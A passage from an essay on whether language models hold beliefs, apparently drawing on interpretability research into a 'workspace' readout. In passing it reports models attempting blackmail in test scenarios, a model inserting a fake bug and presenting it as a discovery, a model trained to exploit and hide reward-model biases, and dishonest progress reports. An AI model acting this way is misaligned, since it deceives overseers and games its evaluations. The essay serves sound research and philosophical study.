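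Nanda suggests instead that the tags might work through the text the model writes, rather than by changing how it uses the emails internally. Removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write that the scenario is fake, and what it has written affects what it does next. He still expects some direct effect, because the model did not attempt blackmail even in the roughly 52 runs where it had not mentioned a test. But if removing the tags had no effect except through the text, the later rate of 7 per cent would predict only about four attempts in those runs, too few for their absence to settle the matter.

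It can also be unclear what the tag applies to. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared as it wrote the word "add". The word seems to describe the bug the model planned to insert, which would be fake even if everything else were real. We can't tell from a bag of concepts whether a model is treating its emails as fake or thinking about faking something.

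In a better case, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. "Fake", "fraud" and "injection" filled the readout. These words fit the results, and the model acted in line with them by leaving the claims out of its answer. But the researchers did not report removing the words in this case, so the words may have accompanied the model's rejection of the claims without causing it.

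### Whose point of view

Developers train a language model in at least two stages. The first produces a base model, which can continue almost any text. Further training teaches it to answer as a particular character, which Anthropic calls the Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in both versions, but only the Assistant version had a settled point of view.

In one comparison, a user wrote that they had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain was gone. As the base model read this, its readout included "pain" and "feels". The further-trained model's readout included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a normal 1,000 milligrams, it included words such as "safe" instead. Both models gave similar replies, but while still reading the user's message, the further-trained model was already assessing the situation as the Assistant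 would.

The base model is a difficult case for anyone who wants to assign every belief an owner. It might continue one text as a doctor and the next as someone who distrusts doctors, and its workspace would support reasoning in both. It seems better to say that the network represents the beliefs of possible speakers than that it believes whatever the current speaker would believe. Otherwise, its beliefs would change with every new text, without any new evidence.

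Further training provides the sort of stable background that Baars associated with the self. Sonnet 4.5 also seems to treat the characters it plays as somewhat separate from itself. When the researchers asked it to play one of 40 roles, such as a demon or a poet, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the readout just before it spoke. This is some reason to attribute beliefs to the Assistant rather than to the characters it plays.

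The workspace evidence does not settle what the Assistant is. Butlin and his co-authors are unsure whether to count each forward pass or a whole conversation as one subject, and they mention Levy's proposal about the systems that make up the agent. For belief, the conversation is the better choice. A single pass ends with one token, but over a conversation, a conclusion the model reaches early can constrain what it does later.

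### Objections the model does not voice

Some of the readouts look like self-monitoring. In one experiment, the researchers told models not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the readouts anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials with the further-trained model, compared with 17 per cent with the base model. For "damn", the figures were 82 per cent and 30 per cent. None of these words appeared when the researchers told the models to think about the concept.

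The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering that it has failed. They warn that the instruction itself, rather than the failure, might cause these words to appear. Comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts would help decide between these explanations, but the models hardly ever succeeded.

Another experiment used questions without an agreed answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The researchers found out which option Sonnet 4.5 preferred and wrote the beginning of its answer so that it chose the other one. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, though the model's answers contained no such objection. In 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had not preferred, in 11 per cent it stopped, and in the one remaining case it wrote that it had no preferences.

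"BUT" does not express a proposition, and the experiment concerned a preference, so the result does not show that the model secretly believes its answer is wrong. The control condition is more relevant to belief. When the researchers made the model begin with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or with an implausible preference attributed to someone else, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped, and it defended the error only 3 per cent of the time. The model's commitment to facts therefore affected what it did next, while its objection to the unwelcome choice appeared only in its internal activity.

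Models can also report content that they have no reason to accept. The researchers told a model that they might have implanted a thought, inserted the direction for "lightning", and asked what it detected. The model reported lightning, and it did the same for most other inserted concepts. It can therefore read out part of its workspace, but it had not formed any opinion about lightning. Dehaene and Naccache ask whether the workspace also represents confidence and the limits of what the model knows, which would be closer to a perspective on what is true. *U-Space* (2026) has since adapted the same averaging method to study uncertainty in models.

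### Which state is the belief

After the swap, a model says a Spanish passage is in French, then continues it in fluent Spanish. There are at least three ways to describe what it believes. It believes the passage is in French if we go by the content it reports and reasons from, but in Spanish if we go by the processes that produce the next sentence. On Schwitzgebel's account, this may be a case like Juliet's, in which neither answer is quite right.

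Another experiment gives some reason to favour the content in the workspace. Models can track how many characters are in a line of text to break the next line at the right place. While a model did this, no numbers appeared in its readout, and swapping number words did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S".

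The hidden count is like one of Stich's subdoxastic states until a question brings it into the workspace. It then becomes both accessible and inferentially integrated, and both changes seem to depend on the J-space. If either the hidden count or the count in the workspace is a belief about the length of the line, it is the one in the workspace, which the model can use to answer a new question.

By the same reasoning, the processes that continue the Spanish passage do not by themselves amount to a belief that it is in Spanish. The word "French" in the workspace is not a belief either, because the same direction would be active if someone asked the model to think about French while copying a sentence. It contributes to a judgement only because the question "What language is this passage in?" makes it part of a proposition, and because the model then uses the answer as settled. The best candidate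 for an occurrent judgement is therefore the content together with its connection to the passage and the way the model uses it. Normally, the passage also produces the content. The swap breaks this link to the evidence, so the result is at best an unfounded judgement.

This would make the judgement last only while the model is working on the question. The model's general knowledge of Spanish, such as the Spanish word for "hello", is in the connections that training has set, which are a better place to look for standing beliefs.

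### Facts trained into a model

Researchers can also teach a model false facts. In a 2025 study, Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models believe such facts. They checked whether a model applied the fact to questions several steps removed from it, whether it held on to the fact when challenged or when examining its own answer, and whether its internal activity resembled that for facts it had learned normally.

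Stating the fact in the prompt or directly editing the model's connections produced shallow results on these measures. Training the model on many invented documents that treated the fact as true often worked much better, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Models gave those claims up more easily and represented them differently from genuine knowledge.

This is closer to a test of belief than seeing what a model will repeat, since it includes inference. Resistance to challenge is harder to interpret, because a firm belief should survive a user asking "Are you sure?" but give way to conclusive evidence against it. A good test would compare how a model responds to each.

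Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. The model had also learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout as the model began to answer ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a version without this training.

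The readout shows that the training left a trace, but a standing belief would not normally come to mind during multiplication. Someone who believes that her boss likes chocolate can calculate a discount without thinking of her boss or chocolate. Nanda notes that this kind of narrow training tends to make a model dwell on the trained subject all the time, so the words may reflect preoccupation rather than belief. The chocolate the model put in its recipes is better evidence of belief.

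A further experiment connects what a model would say about its principles with what it does. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers about honesty when someone interrupted a task to ask. They then tested it, without interrupting, on unfinished tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model had to report on progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing words such as "ethical" and "truth" from its workspace raised the score to 0.22.

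The model's reports had become more honest although nobody had trained it on the reports. This suggests that the workspace links the reasons a model would give to the way it acts. That link matters if believers must be able to answer for what they believe. But honesty is a principle of conduct, and a model could follow it without changing what it takes to be true about the software.

### Language agents

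A bare language model has no lasting memory of its own conversations, but language agents combine a model with stored memories, plans, and ways of observing and acting. In 2024, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued that if global workspace theory is true, such agents are already close to being conscious, and engineers could easily add what is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the presence of a workspace in bare models as "debated" and says that agents come closer to having one, because a shared store of memories feeds their perception, planning and action.

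Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's version of the theory also requires the workspace to manipulate its contents in ways that make them more coherent, both at one time and over time. This requirement brings the workspace closer to belief than the usual four conditions do, since believers try to remove conflicts among the things they accept. But a novelist also removes conflicts from a plot she knows is false, so coherence alone would not make the contents beliefs.

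Language agents have a more practical advantage, which is that their memories can be whole sentences, such as "The bridge is closed, according to the notice at the depot". This sentence specifies what is closed, lasts beyond the current task and records where the information came from, none of which the lens can show. An engineer can read it directly and, when the agent retrieves it, compare it with the contents of the model's workspace.

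Once the agent has booked a ferry, the engineer could also give it the test that separated the two delivery robots, by telling it that the notice is a year old. If the agent then treats the closure as unsettled, the note is working much as a belief would. If the engineer changes the recorded source to that morning's radio news, the agent should keep its booking.
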